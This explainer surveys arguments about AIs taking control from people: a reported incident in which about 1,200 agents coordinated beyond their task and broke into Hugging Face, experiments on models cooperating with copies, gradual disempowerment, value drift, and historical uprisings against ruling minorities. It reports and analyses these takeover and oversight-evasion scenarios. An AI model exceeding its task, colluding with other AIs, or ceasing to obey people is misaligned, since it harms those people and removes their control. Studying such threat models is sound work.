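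Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated anyway, went beyond what they were meant to do, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that large numbers of AIs can organise themselves without being asked, but it is weaker evidence that AIs would unite against people, since these agents came from one company and were all working on the same kind of task.

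### Why they might not

Erdil told Patel that he was not sure "the class of all AI is a natural class". He asked why young people don't coordinate against the old. About half the world's people are under 30 or so, and they could easily overpower people over 70, who own far more per person. But a young doctor in Lagos has more in common with her own grandparents than with a young farmer in Peru, and neither thinks of joining forces against the elderly. AIs that work for two rival banks might likewise have closer ties to their own banks than to each other.

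Patel agreed that people sometimes misuse arguments about classes, as when Marxists ask why one class doesn't rise up against another. But he answered that AIs differ from the young, who are not copies of each other. Another difference, which he didn't mention, is that young people love particular old people and expect to be old themselves, and both facts protect the old.

Barnett thinks AIs may have something like the second reason. New models make older ones obsolete, so an AI that helped to dispossess humans because they had become unproductive might be next. He accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate far better than people can, but doubts that a single coalition of AIs against all humans would form naturally. He thinks older AIs might have as much reason to fear newer ones as people do. How much this fear would protect humans depends on whether AIs care about surviving as individuals,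 since an AI that cared only about its goals would willingly hand over to a successor that shared them.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more general objection on the podcast Bankless in 2023. He said that human societies work very hard to keep the peace among people who want different things, but that those who describe AI catastrophes often just assume AIs have no such problem. He was replying to Yudkowsky, whose scenario he took to involve one AI that finds a way to improve itself faster than all other AIs put together, without its owners noticing. An AI that powerful wouldn't need allies, but anyone who argues that many AIs would act together has to explain how they would coordinate.

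AIs may find some kinds of agreement harder than people do. One reader of Karnofsky's post suggested that if powerful AIs pursued their goals to extremes, even a small difference between two AIs' goals could end their cooperation. People usually want many things in moderation, which leaves room for compromise. An AI that wanted as much of one thing as possible would still gain from dividing resources with a rival if fighting would destroy enough of those resources, but it would always have a reason to cheat on the agreement.

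Low transaction costs help anyone who wants to make a deal, including people who want to make deals with AIs. A company that could hire a million AIs in an afternoon could also hire a million more to guard against them. Patel's point therefore depends on AIs wanting to make deals with each other and finding that easier than making deals with people.

### Do models cooperate with their copies?

Researchers have begun to use economic games to test whether AIs would act together. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Fontana and colleagues, who had three older models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do and tended to forgive opponents that only occasionally betrayed them. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

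Newer models cooperate less when they play only once. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models, and eight of them betrayed the other player almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random. The experimenters then told the models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% but always cooperated at 80% and above. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed the other player at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

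A selfish player can have a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. Two players who are certain to choose alike can get only one of these results, so each does better by holding back. If the other player copies the choice with probability *x* and attacks otherwise, holding back is worth 3,000*x* and attacking is worth 1,000, so holding back is better when *x* is above one third. If the other player instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't copy, *x* has to be above about 71% for holding back to be better.

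Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory it is, because a player's choice is good evidence of what its copy will choose. Causal decision theory implies that both players should attack, since neither's choice causes the other's and each would get more by attacking whatever the other did. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason in this second way. Kundu and colleagues found that most of the cooperation was self-interested, as the models' written reasoning regularly mentioned their own payoffs but hardly ever the total for both players. Cooperation may become more common as models improve, since Anthropic found that more capable versions of Claude had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

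Some results suggest that the models were responding to little more than the word "similar". Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when the experimenters said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they usually decided that the two were very similar. AIs that overestimate how similar they are might cooperate more than they should, at least until one takes advantage of another.

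Larger groups found cooperation much harder. Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much players could lose by being imperfectly similar. Suppose each of *n* players has a similarity of *b* to each of the others, and none wants to change strategy, knowing that the others would probably change in the same way. Each then gets at most *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) less than if all had followed the best common strategy, where *R* is the difference between a player's best and worst possible results. At 95% similarity, the loss for two players is at most 5% of *R*, but for 20 players it could be as much as 62%. For 1,000 players who are 99% similar, the limit is almost the whole of *R*, so it guarantees practically nothing. Slight differences between copies matter far more among a million AIs than between two, although large groups might still cooperate for other reasons, such as contracts or punishment.

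*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves could make them either more or less generous. In each of 20 rounds, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally between two players, so a player got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, but the two did best together if both gave everything. The experimenters told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. In the two-player games, the claim that they were playing themselves was false. The experimenters ran each combination of instructions 100 times.

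The name of the opponent changed average contributions by as much as 4 points out of 10. When GPT-4o was told it was playing against itself, it gave about 2.3 points less if both players had instructions to put the common good first, and about 3 points more if both had instructions to be selfish. Most of these effects shrank to less than a point when the experimenters reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating who the opponent was.

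Long and Teplica also had four real copies of a model play together, 50 times for each set of instructions. When instructed to help the group, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more per round if it was told that the others were copies. When instructed to be selfish, Llama 4 gave less if it was told this. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

These experiments only modestly support the claim that copies will act together. They show that many models treat a copy differently from a stranger, but how they treat it depends on the model, the wording and the size of the group. The stakes were imaginary, and several of the models were small, cheap versions. No model was told it was playing against a human, so the results can't show whether models would side with an AI against a person.

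There is some evidence that models prefer their own work. Long and Teplica cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that models grading summaries were biased towards their own. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could often distinguish their own text from text by people or other models. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own text grew in proportion, even where human readers thought the texts about equally good. But a team led by Davidson asked models to pick out their own answers from a set and found no consistent ability to do so. The models seemed to choose whichever answer they judged best.

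A bias of this kind could still affect people. If companies used one model to screen job applications, it might favour applicants who had used the same model to write theirs. But the bias is towards a model's own output and could count against a rival company's AI as much as against a human, so it gives no reason to expect all AIs to form one side.

### Conquerors who fought each other

Even deeply divided AIs might end up ruling people. Kokotajlo's example, which Patel retold to Erdil, is the conquest of Mexico. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an expedition under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who was then in the Aztec capital. Cortés left some of his men there, marched to the coast, defeated Narváez, and persuaded most of Narváez's soldiers to join him. The quarrel gave the Aztecs an opportunity, and they drove the Spaniards out of the city that summer. A year later Cortés returned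 with a larger force and captured it.

India is a similar case. The British and French trading companies fought each other there in the mid-18th century, each supporting rival Indian rulers. The rulers gained some room to bargain while the war lasted, but the British company won and later governed much of the country. One of Karnofsky's readers made the same point about animals, which may sometimes benefit from human wars but still live in a world that humans control.

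These examples answer Erdil's objection better than the claim that AIs are all alike does. For people to lose control, each group of AIs only has to prefer making peace with another group to sharing power with humans. The AIs don't have to form a single class or hold a common plan. Narváez's soldiers had more to gain by joining Cortés than by helping the Aztecs, and defeated AIs might make a similar choice.

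But these examples fit poorly with the premise about numbers, because the Spaniards in Mexico and the British in India were tiny minorities. They won partly because the people they conquered were divided. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were Indigenous allies of the Spaniards, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and most of the East India Company's troops were Indian. Both cases suggest that coordination matters more than numbers. AIs might therefore not need to outnumber people to take control, and outnumbering people would not be enough if people stayed united and the AIs did not.

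People might also support one group of AIs against another, as the Tlaxcalans supported Cortés against the Aztecs. Tlaxcala did better than its neighbours and kept its own local government and several privileges under Spanish rule. But it had helped replace a rival with an empire it could not influence, and over the following century unplanned epidemics killed most of its people.

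## How influence could pass to AIs without a fight

Companies and governments could gradually disempower people by continuing to give AIs jobs that AIs do better. The AIs would not need to seize power or join forces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, so they can't treat people too badly for too long. A government that let its farmers and soldiers starve would soon run out of food and lose its army. This need for people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

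If AIs did the work, governments and companies would no longer need people for it, and people's votes and purchases would probably lose much of their influence too. This could happen without misaligned AIs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could lose control even if every AI understood and obeyed its instructions.

### The economy, culture and the state

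Payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. A café makes coffee to suit its customers' tastes because they have money, and most of them have money because someone pays them to work.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI could also make those decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strong pressure to let it do so. A company that waited for human approval of every decision would be slower than its rivals. Human experts need years of training, but a company can copy an AI at once. Employers also owe minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for AIs. People who expect AI to take over an occupation will stop training for it, which gives employers another reason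 to automate.

People may get little warning from wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do them all. Shareholders might still do well for as long as the law protected their property. But strikes would achieve little if AIs could replace the strikers. And as AI-run companies bought more from one another, human customers would have less influence over what the economy produced.

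Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and customs that spread from person to person and compete with one another. Some, such as recipes and money, help the people who adopt them. Others do harm, but only within limits, because an ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them. If AIs wrote and passed on most of what people read, such an ideology could survive after its followers were gone.

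A small example comes from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, can adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it, whether or not it was useful to people.

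States need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need helped make governments more responsive. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that get their money from oil have less reason to listen to their citizens, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas obedient machines would follow the order.

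Mowshowitz thinks taxes matter less than this suggests, and that governments listen to people mainly because people can strike, rebel or stop turning up for work. Norway has earned a fortune from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, which seems to support him. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No country has yet shown what happens when a government needs neither its people's money nor their work.

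### Why the three might not protect each other

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these to correct a failure in another can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would make up for lost wages, but people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. A government that protected culture by controlling what AIs could publish would gain power over what voters believed. Giving voters more power over the government would help less if AIs were already shaping their opinions.

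Companies can also use their money to change laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI companies have similar reasons to oppose regulation, and most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that have invested heavily in AI.

Tobacco is a mixed example, because many governments did eventually restrict smoking after doctors and voters pushed for it. The tobacco companies had money, but they could not replace the doctors or the voters. For gradual disempowerment to become permanent, people would probably have to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at roughly the same time, leaving them without enough influence in any one of these to repair the others.

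### From comfort to hunger

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome for each system.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People are rich but make few of the decisions about what the economy produces | People struggle to pay for land, energy and food |
| **Culture** | Human art thrives in a corner, while AIs make and select most of what people see | AIs make culture mainly for one another, or use people in disputes that people can't follow |
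| **State** | Elections continue, but AIs draft the laws and advise the politicians who pass them | The state treats human decisions as a security risk and rules through laws that people can't understand |

Losing influence to AIs could look like success. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

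Competition for scarce resources could lead from the first column to the second. Suppose a family spends 15% of its income on food. Its income then doubles, but food becomes ten times as expensive because AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy. Food now takes 75% of the family's income. If food became fourteen times as expensive, the family couldn't afford its old diet even if it bought nothing else. Films and video games might be almost free by then, but the family could still go hungry.

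Supply chains could fail too. A factory that makes insulin might switch to a more profitable chemical if too few customers could pay, even though its managers had no wish to kill diabetics. If the same thing happened to fertiliser, clean water and power for homes, most people could die, much as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing crops.

Competing AI companies might not step in to feed people, because a company that did so at its own expense would fall behind unless a government or an agreement made its rivals contribute too. Racing AIs might not pause to build shelters for the same reason.

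Deaths might come long after humans lose control. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irreversible loss of control within 1–5 years but thought extinction was 10–20 years away, because robotics is difficult. Andrew Critch has given a 50% chance that humanity cedes control gradually and dies out as a result, with the last deaths most likely in the 2040s. These are personal judgements about a process with no precedent. The gap seems more believable than the dates, since AIs would need a great many robots to replace human physical labour.

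### Five steps in one ministry

Suppose a country's agriculture ministry pays farm subsidies, keeps a grain reserve and decides which land must remain farmland.

1. The ministry uses an AI to draft replies to farmers' letters, and officials read each draft before sending it. Farmers get an answer in a day instead of a month. The ministry could return to the old system within a week.

2. The AI begins to decide subsidy claims, because it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did. Officials hear appeals and check one claim in fifty. A thousand clerks leave, and replacing them would take about a year.

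3. The AI also forecasts harvests better than the ministry's economists, so the minister follows its advice on how much grain to store. The ministry stops hiring young economists. Ten years later the older ones have retired, and nobody there can tell a good forecast from a bad one.

4. Grain traders, banks and insurers have AIs of their own, which deal with the ministry's AI thousands of times an hour. Waiting for a human signature would delay deliveries, so the ministry drops the requirement.

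5. Parliament has told the ministry to increase the value of what the land produces, and each year the AI proposes how to measure this. Data centres and solar farms earn more than wheat, and the companies that run them now pay most of the country's taxes. The minister signs an order releasing the farmland.

The change becomes hard to reverse when the ministry stops hiring economists, a decision that saves money and harms nobody at the time. Until then, the ministry could undo everything in about a year, but afterwards it would have to train a new generation of experts while relying on the system it wanted to replace. Once traders and banks have adapted, the ministry can't go back alone, and switching off its AI for a month might leave shops without bread. Voters could still elect a minister who promised to save the farmland, but she would need an AI to write her plan. Having a rival company's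 AI check the first one's work would help a good deal, but someone would have to judge between them if they disagreed.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that this kind of delegation becomes irreversible because expertise is lost. Urgent crises take staff and money away from long-term work, and rebuilding that expertise later means competing for funds with AI systems that already do the job. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions pass the point of no return after 15–20 years, or 25–35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. Those figures are little more than speculation, since no government has been through the process, but the proposed remedy still makes sense. Sahoo would protect some budgets by law and reserve important decisions for people, even when they are slower, because they lose the ability to govern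 if they don't use it. In the example, the ministry would keep hiring economists whose forecasts were worse than the AI's.

Some companies have already delegated a great deal of work to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model. That figure doesn't show how closely engineers check the code or whether they could still manage without Claude.

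### When the AIs' values drift

Matthew Barnett, who doubts that AIs would gain by a violent takeover, has described a peaceful route to disempowerment that he considers somewhat likely. In his scenario, AIs and robots go from producing a tenth of GDP to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire because their work is no longer worth much, but they keep their titles while AIs do all the work the titles used to involve. At first almost all the AIs are content to serve, though their values differ slightly from ours. Those values then drift, partly because of competitive pressure and partly because the AIs' culture evolves. Eventually the AIs decide to stop listening to people, who end up disempowered or extinct, perhaps only years after the process began.

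Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control even while every AI does as its owner asks, because the owners compete with one another. Barnett's account requires the AIs to change their minds, so it could end in something like a takeover, although people who had already handed over the work might have little left for the AIs to seize.

A reader asked Barnett why loyal AIs would let this happen. The reader argued that an AI that wanted to do whatever people would approve of after careful thought would know that people didn't want its successors to drift, and would watch for the first signs. Barnett replied that humans have never managed to stop their own values from drifting. He said that preventing it would mean controlling what people say and think, that each change looks harmless when it happens, and that many people regard some of the changes as progress.

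The reader thought that most of these obstacles would be smaller for AIs, and this seems right, because developers can inspect, copy and retrain an AI in ways that nobody would accept for a person. But the reader also suggested how drift could still lead to a loss of control. As long as the police and courts work, an owner loses little if one AI's values shift slightly. If millions of owners accept small shifts for this reason, there may one day be enough disloyal AIs for a coup, though no single owner did much to cause it. Careful monitoring would be affordable if everyone did it, but companies in a close race might cut back.

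Barnett put the chance of his scenario at no more than 50%, mainly because it doesn't require AIs to deceive anyone. People could therefore ask the AIs in advance what was likely to happen and how to prevent it. He wasn't sure people would take the advice or be able to agree on carrying it out.

### What conversations with Claude show

Researchers have started to look for disempowerment in how people use AI today. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

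The researchers call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Someone's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

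Severe risks were rare. The most common was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusions about a government plot, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two risks each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. But at that 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

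The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of them. In 0.018%, users acted against their own values. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to say so.

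Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. New models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential. They did so less often when they had acted against their own values, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

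That last result supports one part of the argument for gradual disempowerment, that people may welcome the steps that weaken them. It doesn't show that societies are losing control. The study covers one company's chatbot and treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over months. It also defines empowerment differently from having power. Sharma and colleagues accept that a prisoner can be empowered in their sense, by understanding the situation and acting on genuine values. A population could likewise be well informed and act on its genuine values while having no influence over the economy or the government.

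They do propose a connection. Before AIs replace people altogether, people who work with AIs may outcompete those who work alone. If the AIs distort their partners' judgement, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody really holds. The study doesn't test this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would come closer, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

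### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of this kind leave out conflict. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that would slow it down. He thinks they treat people as onlookers, whereas new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

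He sees the beginnings of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was partly over AI. Many of the workers at risk today are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. He imagines societies splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

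Public opinion gives him some support. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. However, three-quarters worried about electricity prices, so this opposition may have little to do with concern about AIs taking control.

The best answer to Jedlička is that resistance might come too late. Strikes and revolts work mainly because rulers need the people who take part in them. People have the most leverage now, when AI does little obvious damage and many find it useful, and they would lose that leverage as the damage grew. By the time most people wanted to resist, strikes might not disrupt anything, and AI surveillance might let a government prevent protests. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues mention this possibility only in passing, but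 he doesn't explain how a late revolt could succeed despite it.

Resistance would also have to spread across countries, because one that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks that stopping companies and governments from using AI would be much harder than stopping a few laboratories from developing it. Different rules in different places would give the world more chances to avoid mistakes, but they wouldn't remove the pressure to copy whoever was winning.

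Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen whatever it was meant to overthrow, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. His objection is convincing against the idea that decline would be smooth and inevitable. It is a weaker reason to expect people to win, since that depends on whether they resist while employers and governments still need them.

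### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies have begun to argue in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. Once AIs are demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let them decide looks irrational or even wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

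Executives at Anthropic's rivals rejected the idea of a handover, though they did not name the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be "okay" with one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

On the day the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. As Castro reports for Newsweek, he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also thought some uses of AI might need to slow down or stop, especially using AI to build better AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its story. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accuses his rivals of repeating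 slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites an estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

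Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose giving AIs control of society. The agricultural ministry never decided to hand over control either. It gave its AI claims, forecasts and contracts, which are all tasks, and by the time the AI was choosing the ministry's targets, the officials who could have chosen them had gone. Amodei's distinction between giving AIs tasks and giving them control is useful only if someone keeps checking whether the growing collection of tasks amounts to control. The same is true of his rivals' promises of human control, because their companies also sell AIs that do more and more work from start to finish.

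Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry already expect AIs to take increasing control of companies and governments. He calls this view the "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share the view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

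Such a belief could help make itself true. Jedlička gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a government that expects human experts to become useless has little reason to train any. But the same expectation could alarm people into intervening. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that is caused by anticipating powerful AI and may happen before the AI arrives.

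## The comparison with uprisings against ruling minorities

The last premise of the argument for loss of control is based on history and describes a sharper break than the case of the agriculture ministry, where nobody rebels. It holds that when a small group lives on the surplus of a far larger one, the larger group eventually ends the arrangement. Here, people are the small group and AIs are the large one.

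A historical case supports this premise only if the rulers were few, lived mainly on what others produced, and lost their position because the workers took it from them. The word "eventually" also needs a time limit, since almost no ruling class has lasted forever.

### Sparta and the helots

Sparta seems to match the premise closely. Its citizens trained, fought and governed, while helots, an unfree population of fellow Greeks, farmed their land in Laconia and neighbouring Messenia. Scheidel's *Helot Numbers* estimates both populations in the early fifth century BC from how much barley the land could grow. It arrives at about 30,000 Spartans, including women and children, and between 69,000 and 219,000 helots, or roughly two to seven for each Spartan. Herodotus wrote that every Spartan soldier at the battle of Plataea had seven helots with him, but Scheidel thinks so many helots would have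 required the best harvests in his range and the leanest diets.

The surplus came as food. Around 640 BC the poet Tyrtaeus, quoted by the historian Singor, compared the Messenians to overloaded asses bringing their masters half of what their fields bore. Hodkinson, in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy*, thinks the helots probably owed a share of the crop rather than a fixed amount. Their masters lived in Sparta and needed the deliveries both to eat and to remain citizens, since a man who failed to contribute barley flour, wine, cheese and figs to his common mess every month lost his citizenship.

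The Spartans knew the helots might revolt. *Sparta* (Cartledge, 2024) describes how their chief officials declared war on the helots every year, so that a Spartan could kill one without religious guilt. A treaty of alliance from 421 BC included a provision in case of a slave revolt. According to Xenophon, around 398 BC a conspirator named Kinadon showed a possible recruit the estates near the city and pointed out that each had one enemy, the master, and many potential allies.

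Kinadon failed, and so did the helots who revolted after an earthquake in about 464 BC. A Theban army later freed Messenia, whose people had been handing over their crops to the Spartans for at least 270 years. Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BC, and its general Epaminondas invaded soon afterwards. By then Sparta had very few citizens left, and Aristotle thought this shortage of men had destroyed it. The Spartans lost much of their best land and never again dominated Greece, but they survived and kept the helots of Laconia.

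### Saint-Domingue, 1791 to 1804

In the French colony that became Haiti, the workers did far more of the fighting themselves. Around 1789, Saint-Domingue had about half a million slaves, about 30,000 whites and nearly as many free people of colour, some of whom also owned slaves. Slaves outnumbered whites by about 16 to 1. Planters sold the sugar and coffee in Europe and left the slaves little beyond what kept them working. Hodkinson notes that slaves in much of the Caribbean also had plots of land and some time to farm them.

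The French Revolution divided the colony's free population. Whites fought over who should govern, and free people of colour demanded equal rights. In August 1791 slaves in the north revolted and burned the plantations. France abolished slavery in all its territories in February 1794, and the rebel general Toussaint Louverture joined the French Republicans. By 1801 he governed the colony.

Napoleon then sent an army to regain control, and it captured Louverture in 1802. When the former slaves realised that France meant to restore slavery, they took up arms again under Jean-Jacques Dessalines. Yellow fever killed much of the French force, Dessalines defeated the rest in 1803, and Haiti declared independence in 1804.

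Many whites had already fled to Cuba, the United States or France. In the first months of 1804 Dessalines ordered the killing of most of those who remained, and several thousand died. He spared some doctors and priests, as well as Polish soldiers who had deserted from the French army.

### South Africa, 1990 to 1994

White South Africans gave up power without losing a war. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, name them as an example of an elite defined by race, rather than by wealth or military rank as in other countries. In 1990 about one in eight South Africans was white, yet whites received more than half of all income. Much of this inequality came from laws that limited African landownership to about 13% of the country, controlled where Africans could live, and for decades reserved many skilled jobs for whites. These laws kept labour cheap for mines and farms. But most white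 adults had jobs, and the economy relied on their skills, so they were not a pure rentier class.

Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish *de jure* power, which institutions give to a group, from *de facto* power, which comes from what it can do to others by force. Under apartheid the black majority had hardly any *de jure* power. But in the 1980s, strikes and township revolts showed how much *de facto* power it had, while sanctions and a debt crisis made white rule more expensive to maintain.

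In February 1990 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela. Political violence killed about 14,000 people before the election of April 1994, which the ANC won with 63% of the vote. The negotiators had agreed on five years of shared government and on protection for the jobs of white civil servants. Whites lost control of the state but kept their votes, homes and businesses, and remained much richer on average than everyone else.

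### Egypt's slave soldiers

The Mamluks who took Egypt in 1250 were slave soldiers, neither a majority nor farm workers. Most were Turkic, and Muslim rulers bought them abroad as boys, converted them to Islam, trained them for 10 to 15 years and then freed them. Mamluks received the revenue from grants of land, but the land went back to the state when the holder died, and their sons could not become Mamluks, so they could not easily found dynasties. The essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* compares this system to training an AI to be loyal.

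Sultan al-Salih Ayyub distrusted his relatives, so he bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. Egypt had several million inhabitants. Louis IX of France invaded in 1249, and al-Salih died during the campaign. His widow concealed his death, and the Mamluks defeated the French. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived and threatened to purge the Mamluk commanders, and the Mamluks killed him on 2 May 1250.

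The commanders ruled first through the widow and then through a child from the old dynasty. *Today in Middle Eastern history the massacre of the citadel 1811* (2017) describes the change of power as a messy process that took about ten years. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, and the Mamluks remained a powerful class there long afterwards. Some of the old ruling family also survived, and one branch kept governing the Syrian city of Hama into the 14th century.

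The Mamluk case does not support the premise, because one small group replaced another while the farmers kept paying taxes. It may still be a better guide to AI than Sparta. If a few AI systems controlled a country's weapons and power stations, they could take power as the Mamluks did, without help from billions of other AIs.

*al-Mamluk Takeover* claims that the old dynasty took no precautions, but it also describes rules about sons and land that seem to have been precautions. Those rules limited what one Mamluk could pass on to his family but did nothing to stop a thousand Mamluks from acting together. Housing them on one island probably made acting together easier.

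### How rarely revolts succeed

Looking at attempted uprisings is a fairer test than collecting examples of ruling minorities that fell. According to *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, a history page from the French national library (BnF), historians have identified more than 100 armed slave rebellions in the Americas, and about as many conspiracies that came to nothing. Most rebellions involved a few dozen people. Only about fifteen had 1,000 or more enslaved participants, and nearly half of those took place in Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793.

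Haiti is the only country founded by a slave uprising, according to *Spartacus and the Third Servile War*. One success in more than 100 rebellions is a rate below 1%, or about half that if failed conspiracies count as attempts. Apart from the uprising in Saint-Domingue, as Haiti was then called, there were at least eight large rebellions, and none overthrew a colony's government.

Overthrow is a demanding standard, though, and many rebels did not seek it. Genovese argues in *From Rebellion to Revolution* that before the French Revolution, slave rebels mostly wanted to set up self-governing villages on African models. Some succeeded. In Jamaica, Britain failed to defeat communities of escaped slaves and signed treaties with them in 1739. AIs that wanted to be left alone might likewise prefer to leave, particularly if they could build in space.

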